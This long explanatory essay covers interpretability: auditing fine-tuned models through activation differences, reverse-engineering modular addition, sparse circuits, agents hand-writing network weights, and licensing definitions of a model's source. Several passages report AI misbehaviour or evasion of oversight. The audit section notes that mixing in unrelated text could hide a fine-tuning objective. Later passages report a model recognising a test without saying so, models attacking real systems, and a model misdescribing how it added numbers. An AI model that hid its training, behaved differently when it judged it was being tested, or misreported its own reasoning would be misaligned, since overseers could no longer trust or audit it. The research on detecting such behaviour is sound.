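An auditor may need only a general description of the training examples, rather than the examples themselves. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found a simple way to get such a description from a model's internals. They ran 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the differences between the two versions' activations on the first five tokens. Then they amplified this average difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests.

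The answers often resembled the fine-tuning data. One model, trained on risky financial advice, began to recommend high-growth stocks when the researchers asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They also translated the difference into related words, which for this model included "stocks", "investments" and "options".

To measure how much this reveals, Minder and colleagues asked AI agents based on GPT-5 to work out what each of 33 models had learned in fine-tuning, without seeing the data. The models had between 1 billion and 32 billion weights, and their fine-tuning had taught them false facts, harmful advice, a hidden preference or a word-guessing game. Some agents could only chat with the original and fine-tuned versions of each model, while others also received the results from the activation differences. A separate model graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to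 5, where 2 generally meant a broadly correct answer.

| What the agent had | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and chat | 5 | 91% | 30% |

Access to the internals clearly helped more than extra questions did. But the task was easier than a realistic audit because each model's fine-tuning examples all shared a subject. Minder and colleagues think the models overfit to this subject by representing it constantly, even in unrelated text. Removing the difference made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and, in two of three cases, better at predicting ordinary text.

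The traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed in other data. When they used equal amounts of ordinary web text and documents containing false facts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Broad fine-tuning, the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot, left little or no detectable trace. Someone who wanted to hide a model's fine-tuning objective could probably weaken this method by adding unrelated text, although doing so also weakened what some models learned.

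Minder and colleagues gave none of the agents the fine-tuning data, so the contest doesn't show whether access to data is more useful than access to weights. The answer probably depends on the case. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. An auditor with its training data could have read those facts directly, while an agent using the activation differences identified the subject but received a grade of only 3. Another model had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, by training on lists of numbers. A reader would have found nothing about cats in that data, but the agent with the activation differences identified the preference without asking the model any questions.

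## Modular addition explained from its weights and from its training

For one small task, addition modulo p, researchers have both worked out the network's algorithm from its trained weights and derived much of it from the training objective. Addition modulo p means adding two numbers, dividing by p and keeping the remainder. For example, 3 + 6 modulo 7 is 2, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2.

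The network chooses among p answers. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 4 comes after 3. There are only p² possible questions, so a dataset can list the right answer to every one, unlike the library's five receipts. A complete dataset determines what the network should output, but not how it should compute it.

### Memorizing first, generalizing later

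In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported grokking, the delayed generalization that Cullen and colleagues later studied. Some networks in the 2022 paper, trained on small datasets generated by mathematical rules, went from guessing to perfect accuracy on unseen examples.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that added modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

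The delay depended on the amount of data. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalized immediately, while those trained on 20% or less still hadn't generalized after 40,000 passes. Grokking also required weight decay or something similar. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorizing becomes more complex with every extra pair, while the general algorithm does not. Beyond a certain amount of data, a pressure toward small weights therefore favors the general algorithm. Barez and colleagues report that Varma and coauthors used a similar account to predict "ungrokking" and then confirmed the prediction. In ungrokking, a network that has generalized returns to memorizing after further training on less data.

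### The algorithm in the weights

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues recovered turns addition into rotation. For a frequency k, the network places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, and represents it by the sine and cosine of that angle. It adds the angles for a and b using the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching identity for sines. It then scores each possible answer c by how closely its angle matches the combined angle, and adds up these scores over a few frequencies:

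score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

When c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p, so every cosine reaches its maximum of 1. The table shows the scores for 3 + 6 modulo 7 with frequencies 1 and 2.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
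| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer leads by 1.60, but with k = 1 alone it would lead by only 0.38. Extra frequencies matter more for larger p. The network that added modulo 113 used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Frequency 14 alone would give 0.998 to an answer that is wrong by 8, almost as much as to the right one. Frequency 35 gives that wrong answer −0.990, so adding the two puts it far below the right answer.

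Nanda and colleagues tested this account and found that a weighted sum of cosines at the five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in their activations. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by 3% and didn't change the accuracy.

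They also removed parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, a tiny improvement in absolute terms because the loss was already below one millionth. Deleting the ten directions in the last layer's activations that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies gave a stronger result, raising the loss to 5.27, above the 4.73 that random guessing would give.

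Once the researchers knew the circuit, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies kept, and again with only those five removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized pairs and hardly used these frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied on them more and more, although the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. After that, weight decay removed the memorized answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped.

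These measurements depended on the reverse engineering, because nobody knew which five frequencies to track until training had finished. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that checks all 56 possible frequencies, but it still requires knowing that the network works with frequencies.

### Deriving the waves from the margin

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked why training leads to sines and cosines, and their explanation uses the margin. The margin on one question is the right answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score, and a network's margin is the smallest of these across all questions. Larger weights automatically increase the margin, so a fair comparison has to limit the total size of the weights.

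An earlier theorem by Wei and coauthors provides the link to training. Suppose training minimizes the usual classification loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights. As the penalty shrinks toward zero, the margin of the networks that minimize this sum, relative to the size of their weights, approaches the largest possible value. Morwani and colleagues could therefore study the largest-margin networks instead of following training step by step.

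Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) neurons, for a prime p greater than 2 and a dataset that contains all p² pairs. Each neuron has separate weights u for the first number, v for the second and w for the answer, and adds this to the score of answer c:

(u(a) + v(b))² × w(c)

The limit on size is unusual because it applies to the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. Under these conditions, in every network with the largest margin, each neuron's u, v and w are cosine waves with the same frequency, and the phases of u and v add up to the phase of w. Each frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 also appears in at least one neuron of every such network.

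The proof begins with the average margin over all questions and wrong answers. Expanding the square gives three terms, and on average only 2 × u(a) × v(b) × w(c) makes a difference. Any list of weights is a sum of waves. Averaging over every pair cancels the products of waves with different frequencies, so if the phases match, the neuron's average margin is proportional to

Σ U_j V_j W_j

where U_j, V_j and W_j are the amplitudes of u, v and w at frequency j. The limit on the neuron's size restricts the sum of their squares. Doubling the three amplitudes at one frequency multiplies their product by eight but uses only four times as much of the allowance. A neuron therefore does best with a single frequency. Dividing the allowance equally between two would reduce its contribution to about 71% of the maximum.

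A network whose right answers lead by a wide margin on average could still have a small lead in some cases. Morwani and colleagues therefore constructed a network, with eight neurons for each frequency, in which all wrong answers to a question get the same score. In the modulo 7 example, adding the frequency k = 3 raises the right answer's score to 3 and gives every wrong answer −0.5. The smallest lead then equals the best possible average lead, so no network can have a larger margin. With the same total allowance, the right answer's smallest lead would be 0.38 using one frequency, 0.80 using two equally and 1.17 using all three. Morwani and colleagues also showed that every network with the largest margin must use all the frequencies.

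Morwani and colleagues chose a penalty that adds up cubes because a neuron's output grows with the cube of its weights, so dividing the work among more neurons doesn't increase the penalty. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, count this non-standard penalty among the limits of earlier theory. When Morwani and colleagues trained a network modulo 71 under the theorem's conditions, its margin approached the predicted value and almost every neuron had a single frequency. The result doesn't seem to depend entirely on the penalty, because with ordinary max(0, …) units and the usual squared penalty, the strongest frequency still typically made up about 90% of a neuron's signal.

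They also constructed a network that memorizes every pair without favoring any frequency, and they argue that training doesn't reach such solutions because their margins are smaller. But the constructed network needs two neurons per pair, or 10,082 for addition modulo 71, and the trained networks had 500. The comparison therefore doesn't show that training steered the networks away from a memorizing solution they could have implemented.

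The theorem doesn't determine which neuron gets which frequency in a particular run or when the waves appear, and gradient descent may stop at a solution whose margin isn't the largest. The theorem also can't explain grokking, because the dataset is complete and so leaves no unseen pairs.

### How starting weights select a frequency

He and colleagues tracked the network during training, mostly on the complete dataset modulo 23, which has 11 frequencies. At the start, each neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. Training strengthens a frequency faster if it is already strong and if the phases of its input and output waves nearly match.

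A simplified version shows how one frequency takes over. Suppose the phases already match and a frequency's strength x grows at the rate x². Two frequencies that start at strengths 0.12 and 0.10 reach 3.0 and 0.5 by time 8, so a 20% lead grows to 500%. He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism, and proved a version of it for neurons that square their input and start with very small weights. In that setting, someone could work out each neuron's final frequency from the starting weights before training begins.

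He and colleagues also trained a network on 75% of the pairs to study grokking. As in Nanda and colleagues' experiment, the network memorized first, and weight decay later removed what it didn't need. But He and colleagues think an imperfect version of the cosine solution was already forming during memorization, whereas Nanda and colleagues found that their network wasn't using its final frequencies at that stage. The weights in He and colleagues' network were also still growing when it began to generalize, while those in Nanda and colleagues' network were shrinking as its circuit formed. The two networks had different architectures, datasets and weight decay, so there may be more than one route to the same solution.

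The layers may also change at different times. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that the output weights in such networks usually form a recognizable circle before the input representations settle.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can use the same circles in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. The standard kind learned the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. In the other kind, they fixed the attention so that it couldn't adapt to the input, which removed the easiest way to multiply sines and cosines. That network learned a method they call the pizza.

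A pizza network averages the points for a and b, which gives a point inside the circle. The line from the center through this point shows half the combined angle, and a later layer doubles it. The scores are

score(c) = Σ |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor is the distance of the average point from the center. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is the center. The same is true of 2 and 8, so the method gives both pairs the same result although their sums differ. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the factor is only 0.22 at k = 1 but 0.90 at k = 2, so the second frequency makes up for the first. The right answer leads by 0.76 instead of the clock method's 1.60, and the closest wrong answers are now 5 and 6.

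He and colleagues found a related weakness in networks that use the same input weights for both numbers. When such a network adds a and b, the wrong answers 2a and 2b get peaks half as high as the right answer's, even with every frequency present. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, these are the same wrong answers as before, 6 and 5.

Zhong and colleagues tested the pizza account by restricting the network's input representations to one circle at a time. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The network answered 33% of questions correctly with one circle and 91% with three, while the clock network reached 100% with three. Some networks used both methods at once. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues tried every input to confirm that the layer doubles the angle, but did not explain how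 it does so. The paper describes the layer as performing numerical integration.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that you can identify any whole number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and 13. If the remainder after division by 7 is 3, the number could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If the remainder after division by 13 is 10, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. In a network, each neuron responds to a group of answers that lie close together on its frequency's circle, and the right answer is the one that the groups for different frequencies have in common.

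McCracken and colleagues found such neurons in the first layer of clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves preserved accuracy across a wide range of training settings, although the later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves.

Their theory also explains why a few frequencies are enough. By their formula, four randomly chosen frequencies modulo 113 give at least a 50% chance that every wrong answer scores less than 90% of the right answer's score. For a modulus ten times as large, six are enough. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also argues for a common solution. It shows that the pizza algorithm's representations are a flattened form of a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and that the networks it compares convert positions on this surface into scores in the same way.

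The dispute is mostly about how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare clocks and pizzas to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently. That seems a fair description of the overall strategy. But with one circle left, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. Predicting which questions a damaged network will get wrong therefore still requires knowing which kind it is.

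### Predicting seeds, removals and architectures

Retraining with a new random seed tests both explanations. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with the same settings but different seeds, and all of them learned the same algorithm, using different frequencies.

| Run | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
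| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Someone who knew only the circuit from the main run could have guessed that the next network would use cosines, but not which ones. The margin theorem would have given the wrong number of frequencies, all 56, because these networks don't meet its conditions. Only the account by He and colleagues uses the starting weights, so it comes closest to predicting the outcome of a particular seed. But their proof doesn't cover transformers or explain why only a few frequencies survive in them.

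The circuit is much more useful for predicting the effect of a removal. It shows that removing the frequency k = 2 from the example modulo 7 would cut the right answer's lead from 1.60 to 0.38. In the main network, 44 neurons worked at frequency 14, so removing one of them should only weaken that cosine. The margin theorem gives the shape of each neuron's weights but doesn't identify which neurons share a frequency in a given network. Someone has to find them by inspecting the weights or following the training run from its start.

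The effect of changing the architecture depends on whether the change comes before or after training. He and colleagues replaced max(0, x) in a finished network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with x or x³. The finished weights explain these results because the neurons' phases are evenly spread. Since max(0, x) is half of x plus half of |x|, the x parts cancel and the network depends on |x|.

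Neither kind of explanation has done well at predicting the effects of changes made before training. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a second hidden layer or trainable input representations reduces the number of frequencies from about half of p to a handful, and they don't know why. Knowing the circuit did lead to one useful experiment. The clock algorithm needs multiplication, which attention can supply, so Zhong and colleagues tested what a network would do without adjustable attention and discovered the pizza algorithm.

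### Whether theory could have come first

Nanda and colleagues observed the circuit before Morwani and colleagues set out to explain it by derivation. Morwani and colleagues' proof method starts with a guess that they then verify. Already knowing the answer must have helped them choose a setting in which the proof would work.

Still, a mathematician might have found the derivation without seeing any weights. Breaking functions into waves is a standard way to study problems that repeat in a cycle, and the first half of the proof derives single frequencies rather than assuming them. Gromov had also written down a family of cosine networks for this task in 2023, and that family includes the network in Morwani and colleagues' proof.

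Another task in the same paper, sparse parity, gives some evidence that a theoretical derivation can come before the circuit is found. The network receives a list of entries that are each 1 or −1 and must give the product of a few particular entries. Morwani and colleagues derive a solution that they don't present as an explanation of an earlier circuit, and the weights of a trained network matched it. However, this solution is much simpler than the one for modular addition, with weights of equal size on the relevant entries and zero on the others.

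Without knowing the circuit, researchers would have had little reason to think that a theorem about squared neurons and cubed lengths described a transformer. They might also have expected 56 frequencies instead of five. Agreement between the two kinds of explanation can also mislead. Morwani and colleagues extended their theorem to tasks such as combining permutations and derived features that matched those Chughtai and coauthors had found by reverse engineering. But according to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and coauthors later examined the same kind of network and found that it used a different algorithm. A derivation can therefore be right about a network's features without establishing how the network uses them.

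The margin proof also depends on the symmetry of the task, which makes all its questions equivalent. Ordinary text has no comparable symmetry, so a similar derivation for a language model would be much harder to start. By contrast, Simon and colleagues expect a general theory of training to apply to large, realistic networks but fail in many small or handcrafted cases.

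## Recovering algorithms from larger models, and writing weights by hand

Nanda and colleagues could recover an algorithm for modular addition partly because their network had learned one that fits in a few lines. A language model learns arithmetic only as a small part of predicting text, so it may not learn an algorithm that short, and reverse engineering can't recover one that training hasn't produced.

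### How language models add

In 2024 Nikankin and coauthors looked for an arithmetic algorithm in several language models. They concluded that the models relied on many neurons that each responded to a simple pattern in the numbers, rather than on a general method or a memorized answer to every sum. For example, a neuron might become active when the first number falls in a certain range, and make certain answers more likely. No single neuron determines the answer, but their combined effect usually favors the right one.

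In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel pathways. One estimates the sum, and the other works out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

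A network can fail to learn a short program that would solve its task. Schoolbook addition, for example, takes a few lines of code and works for numbers of any length. Small networks learned the Fourier algorithm for modular addition when trained only on that task, usually with weight decay. A language model has spare neurons and may gain little from replacing heuristics that mostly work.

### Connections that serve no purpose

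Researchers have hoped to turn a language model's weights into readable source code since at least 2021, when Elhage, Nanda and colleagues expressed that hope in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. One obstacle is that many of a network's connections may do nothing useful.

Suppose a network stores five features as evenly spaced directions in a plane, an example of superposition. A neuron that reads the first feature at full strength also picks up 0.31 of each of its two neighbors and −0.81 of each of the other two. Someone inspecting the weights would find five connections, although the network may need only one.

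Two features that never occur together can still have a strong connection between them. Anthropic researchers found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens for this reason. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls such connections "interference weights" if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. Reverse engineering therefore needs some data besides the weights, because telling which connections matter requires knowing which features occur together, and that depends on the text the model processes.

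### Training networks with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), tried to prevent the tangle during training. They trained transformers on Python code with the usual loss, but after every update they set all but the largest weights in each layer's tables to zero. In their sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't spread a concept across many other neurons, and a reader can follow every connection it has.

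They tested the networks on 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they removed as many parts of the network as they could while keeping the loss on the task low, removing each part by freezing it at its average activation. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance.

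In one task, the network has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has 12 parts and nine connections. Early in the network, one neuron responds to either kind of opening mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. A programmer might similarly use one variable for where the string began and another for the type of mark.

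Another circuit decides whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. The network averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold, whereas a programmer would count the open brackets. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but 0.05 over 40, which is less than a single bracket averages over 10. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would fool the network, and found that they did, even before any parts had been removed. An extra opening bracket in an earlier comment also fooled it.

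Reverse engineering showed that the network averages brackets, which the training data would not have revealed, and the researchers found the fault without searching through thousands of inputs. But they interpreted only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. Some parts of these circuits also responded to other things elsewhere in the training data.

For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss, so the network is less capable. Making the network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues have had difficulty keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call sparse networks extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. In preliminary work on a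 possible way around this, they trained a sparse network alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned translations between the two sets of activations, so that the sparse network could serve as a readable stand-in.

Gao and colleagues made circuits more readable by changing how the optimizer updates the weights, while keeping the same kind of data and loss. Cammarata's image classifiers became more readable after changes to the architecture. A network's readability therefore depends partly on the training recipe, not only on how complicated the task is.

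### Writing the weights directly

If someone writes a network's weights by hand, the network has source code from the start. The idea is as old as neural networks, since McCulloch and Pitts chose every connection in their small logical networks in 1943. Tracr, a compiler for transformers, translates programs in a small language called RASP into weights. But Karpathy remarked in his 2017 essay that coding directly in weights is hard, and modern networks have far too many weights for a person to set one at a time.

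AI agents have recently become good at writing small networks. Takehi and coauthors named the practice "weight-space programming" in November 2026. Later that month, *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 13 algorithmic tasks, such as multiplying five-digit numbers and rewriting dates in a standard format. An agent received a file that defined a small transformer, with an empty function for setting its weights, and was not allowed to train it. The agent made 30 to 50 attempts at each task and saw its accuracy on 200 examples after each one.

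The strongest agent, based on Claude Opus 5.5, attempted every task twice. All 26 runs reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples. On average, the runs reached at least 99% accuracy within the first tenth of their attempts and spent the rest making the networks smaller. The smallest networks to get every visible example right had a median of 166 weights. To check for hidden training, Mehta and colleagues altered the task data and reran the code that set the weights. The weights didn't change in the cases they could check, which were about 98% of the Opus attempts.

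One network finds the greatest common divisor of two three-digit numbers, the largest number that divides both. It uses a version of Euclid's algorithm. Any number that divides A and B also divides the difference between them, so the network can repeatedly replace

(A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B))

without changing the answer. For 84 and 36, the steps are as follows:

| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
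| Start | 84 | 36 |
| 1 | 48 | 36 |
| 2 | 12 | 36 |
| 3 | 24 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 0 | 12 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 |

After that, the pair stays at (12, 0), and 12 is the answer. The network performs each step with three units of the same kind as in the fines network. One way to do this is

p = max(0, A − B), q = max(0, B − A), r = max(0, B)

new A = p + q, new B = r − q

All 12 weights in this version are 1, −1 or 0. At step 3, for instance, A is 12 and B is 36, so p is 0, q is 24 and r is 36, which gives the new pair (24, 12). The network repeats its block of three units 1,000 times, which is the number of steps the pair (999, 1) takes to reach (1, 0).

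The agent also found a more compact network that takes larger steps. It replaces A with the distance from A to the nearest multiple of 64 × B, then does the same with 16 × B, 4 × B and B, and finally swaps the two numbers. For 84 and 36, the first two replacements change nothing, the third gives 60 and the fourth gives 12, so the first round ends with (36, 12). The second round ends with (12, 0). Attention heads at the start assemble each number from its digits, and another at the end produces the answer one digit at a time.

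The script that sets these networks' weights is source code in every sense that the library's ten lines are. A person can read it, edit it, and learn from its comments what the agent intended. It also determines what happens on inputs that nobody tested. Mehta and colleagues warn that perfect test scores don't guarantee correct answers on all inputs, but a person reading the script can predict some of the failures. For example, with only 1,000 steps, the first network would run out of steps on the inputs 5,000 and 1.

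The figure of 166 weights slightly understates the programs' length, because the agent could also change the architecture, and an instruction such as "repeat this block 1,000 times" uses no weights.

### Whether language has a short source

Mehta and colleagues also gave the agent four language tasks. The resulting networks had about 190,000 weights, roughly a thousand times as many as those for the algorithmic tasks, and were less accurate. On three tasks they scored well above the baseline of always giving the most common answer, but they scored below it on the fourth, which was judging whether two sentences are paraphrases.

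The best network for judging whether a sentence is positive or negative has one neuron for each of 1,515 word patterns that the agent wrote. An attention layer detects earlier words such as "not" and reverses any positive evidence that follows them, and a final layer adds everything up. The network for classifying questions has about 400 keyword patterns and reached 87.3% accuracy. According to its description, it fails when a keyword is missing or the wrong noun takes priority.

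The best program an agent has found only sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest one, so it can't show that language has no short source, as Lillicrap and Kording's argument about balloons and clowns would suggest. On the algorithmic tasks, agents based on the weaker models Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 were almost as accurate as Opus, but their smallest perfect networks had medians of 41,600 and 100,000 weights, respectively. Someone with only the Haiku results might have concluded that greatest common divisors have no short source either. Mathematicians have also proved that no general procedure can determine the length of the shortest program for a task.

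A better argument applies to facts. Suppose a program must match 200 countries with their capitals, and the names give no clues. There are about 10^375 possible ways to match them, so identifying the right one takes about 1,245 bits on average, however clever the programmer is. The bits add up for facts that don't follow from one another, and language models learn a great many such facts.

In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (Ok and Lee, 2026), AI agents wrote models to answer multiple-choice science questions. The agents could choose any architecture, and agents based on three different language models all chose a table of facts with a fixed procedure for searching it. The table in Claude Opus 5.5's first version had 4,288 rows. For a question about which adaptation helps a bird fly, the model chooses "hollow bones" because one row contains the sentence "Hollow bones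 make birds light so they can fly". The accompanying table compares this approach with others on four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%.

| How the model got its weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best small network trained from scratch on 3,358 questions | 32.7% |
| Agent wrote weights for a two-layer transformer | 36.1% |
| Agent wrote a table of facts, first version | 50.8% |
| Agent wrote a table of facts, fifth version | 54.4% |
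| Qwen3.5-0.8B, pretrained on text and fine-tuned on the questions | 82.1% |

The written tables are easy to edit. In the first version, deleting one line changed an average of 0.9 answers out of 3,530, whereas adding a sixth receipt to the library's data changed fines that nobody had edited. The model's answers are also easy to explain, because using only the best-matching fact for each option still gave 49.1% accuracy.

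A source for this kind of knowledge can therefore be long but still readable, like an encyclopedia. The gap between 54.4% and 82.1% is harder to interpret, because the pretrained model may store many more facts, or it may combine them in ways a simple search can't. Ok and Lee didn't try to separate these explanations.

Other parts of language seem to have short programs. Continuing a repeated sequence takes two attention heads, and matching quotation marks takes nine connections in a sparse network. A whole language model probably has no short source, because of the facts it contains, but that doesn't mean all its abilities are equally hard to describe.

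### What a short description leaves out

Mehta and colleagues tested readability by asking an agent to describe each finished network in at most 200 words. A new agent then rebuilt the network from the description and the task. All the rebuilt algorithmic networks reached 100% accuracy, and the rebuilt language networks lost about 1.4 percentage points on average.

We can learn little about the descriptions from accuracy on the algorithmic tasks, because agents without a description also reached 100%. The networks' sizes are better evidence. Networks rebuilt from descriptions had 1.74 times as many weights as the originals, while those built without descriptions had 2,043 times as many. On the language tasks, the rebuilt networks also behaved more like the originals than the control networks did.

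Even so, 200 words can't list 1,515 word patterns, so the new agent must have supplied most of them from its own knowledge of English. Such a short description is like a program that calls a very large library, where the library is a language model that nobody can fully read.

Writing a network's weights by hand also depends on already knowing a solution. Mehta and colleagues say that current agents combine familiar methods and don't invent new computational principles. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about networks that play unpublished games. Agents that knew a game's rules wrote weights that worked on new levels, and worked better there than weights trained on the levels the agents had seen. The rules contained information that the example levels didn't, just as the library's code contains a cap that no receipt reaches. However, the written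 networks came close to the agents' own Python programs but didn't surpass them, and a single standard reinforcement learning update destroyed most of the networks' ability. The paper suggests that agents first find a symbolic solution and then express it in weights, so the result is still an ordinary program in the form of a network.

### Reading weights that nobody wrote

The reader of a trained network doesn't know in advance which algorithm to look for. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of some small image classifiers as text, with no way to run them. The model correctly identified a network trained on CIFAR-10 and found the pattern in the last layer that separates vehicles from animals.

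Ahmed then changed the order of the network's ten outputs. The model still found the two groups, but it named the classes as if they were in their usual order and got every name wrong. It also described a satellite-image classifier as an animal classifier, and labeled one output "frog" although a feature supporting that output responded most strongly to trees. Ahmed concludes that the model combined accurate local arithmetic with memorized information about well-known datasets and didn't trace the computation. Most of the tests were single runs of one model, so this is early evidence.

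The evidence on whether AI models can edit a network's weights is mixed. By Ahmed's account, Takehi and coauthors report that GPT-6 Astra raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights. But *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several models on 42 tasks and found that the models could read small networks and write working control programs, but couldn't yet repair language models. An agent may also find a useful edit by trial and error, without understanding the network.

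### Anthropic's change of priorities

Over the year before December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted from seeking complete explanations of models toward nearer-term safety work, and Lindsey gives several reasons. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading their output. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Models have also already misbehaved in serious ways, including attacks on real computer systems, and investigators need to find out why. Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult.

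*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for investigating a language model through text descriptions of its activations. One copy of the model translates an activation into text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Because the training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

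This is like inspecting a running program's memory, which can show what the program is keeping track of but not its code. It may be enough to catch a model that is hiding something. But it doesn't show what the model would do in a situation nobody has observed, which is the main thing a programmer learns from source code.

Lindsey's team still wants to explain causes, including how training will affect a model's future alignment. This goal is closer to explaining a model by its training than the older goal of describing every mechanism was.

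Others still pursue the older goal, which Barez and colleagues call "ambitious interpretability". Cammarata makes the most optimistic case for it. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with about 32 billion weights, roughly 90% of neurons had one main function when positive and negative activations were counted separately, and only about 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model, even by its most generous measure.

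Cammarata thinks many neurons seem to have unrelated jobs because those jobs developed from a single earlier one during training. One neuron detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", in which "iy" never appears. Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination was arbitrary. This supports Saphra's view that training history can help researchers interpret the final weights.

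Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how strictly one defines a single job and how many weak activations one counts. Knowing what each neuron responds to is only part of knowing the program. In Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit, a researcher could correctly label one part "open bracket detector" and another "nesting depth" and still miss the averaging that makes the network fail on long lists.

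## What licensing bodies count as the source of a model

Researchers can work without agreeing on what a network's source is, but free-software organizations need an answer because their rules depend on source code. Free software is software that users may run for any purpose, study, change, and share with or without their changes. Users can do little studying or changing without the source.

The usual test comes from the *GNU General Public License version 3*, which many free programs use. It defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it" and any other form as object code. This definition covers only one of the four roles of source code, the place where programmers make changes. That is enough for an ordinary program, because the text programmers prefer to edit is also the text they can read and the text that determines what the program does.

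### Preferred for which change

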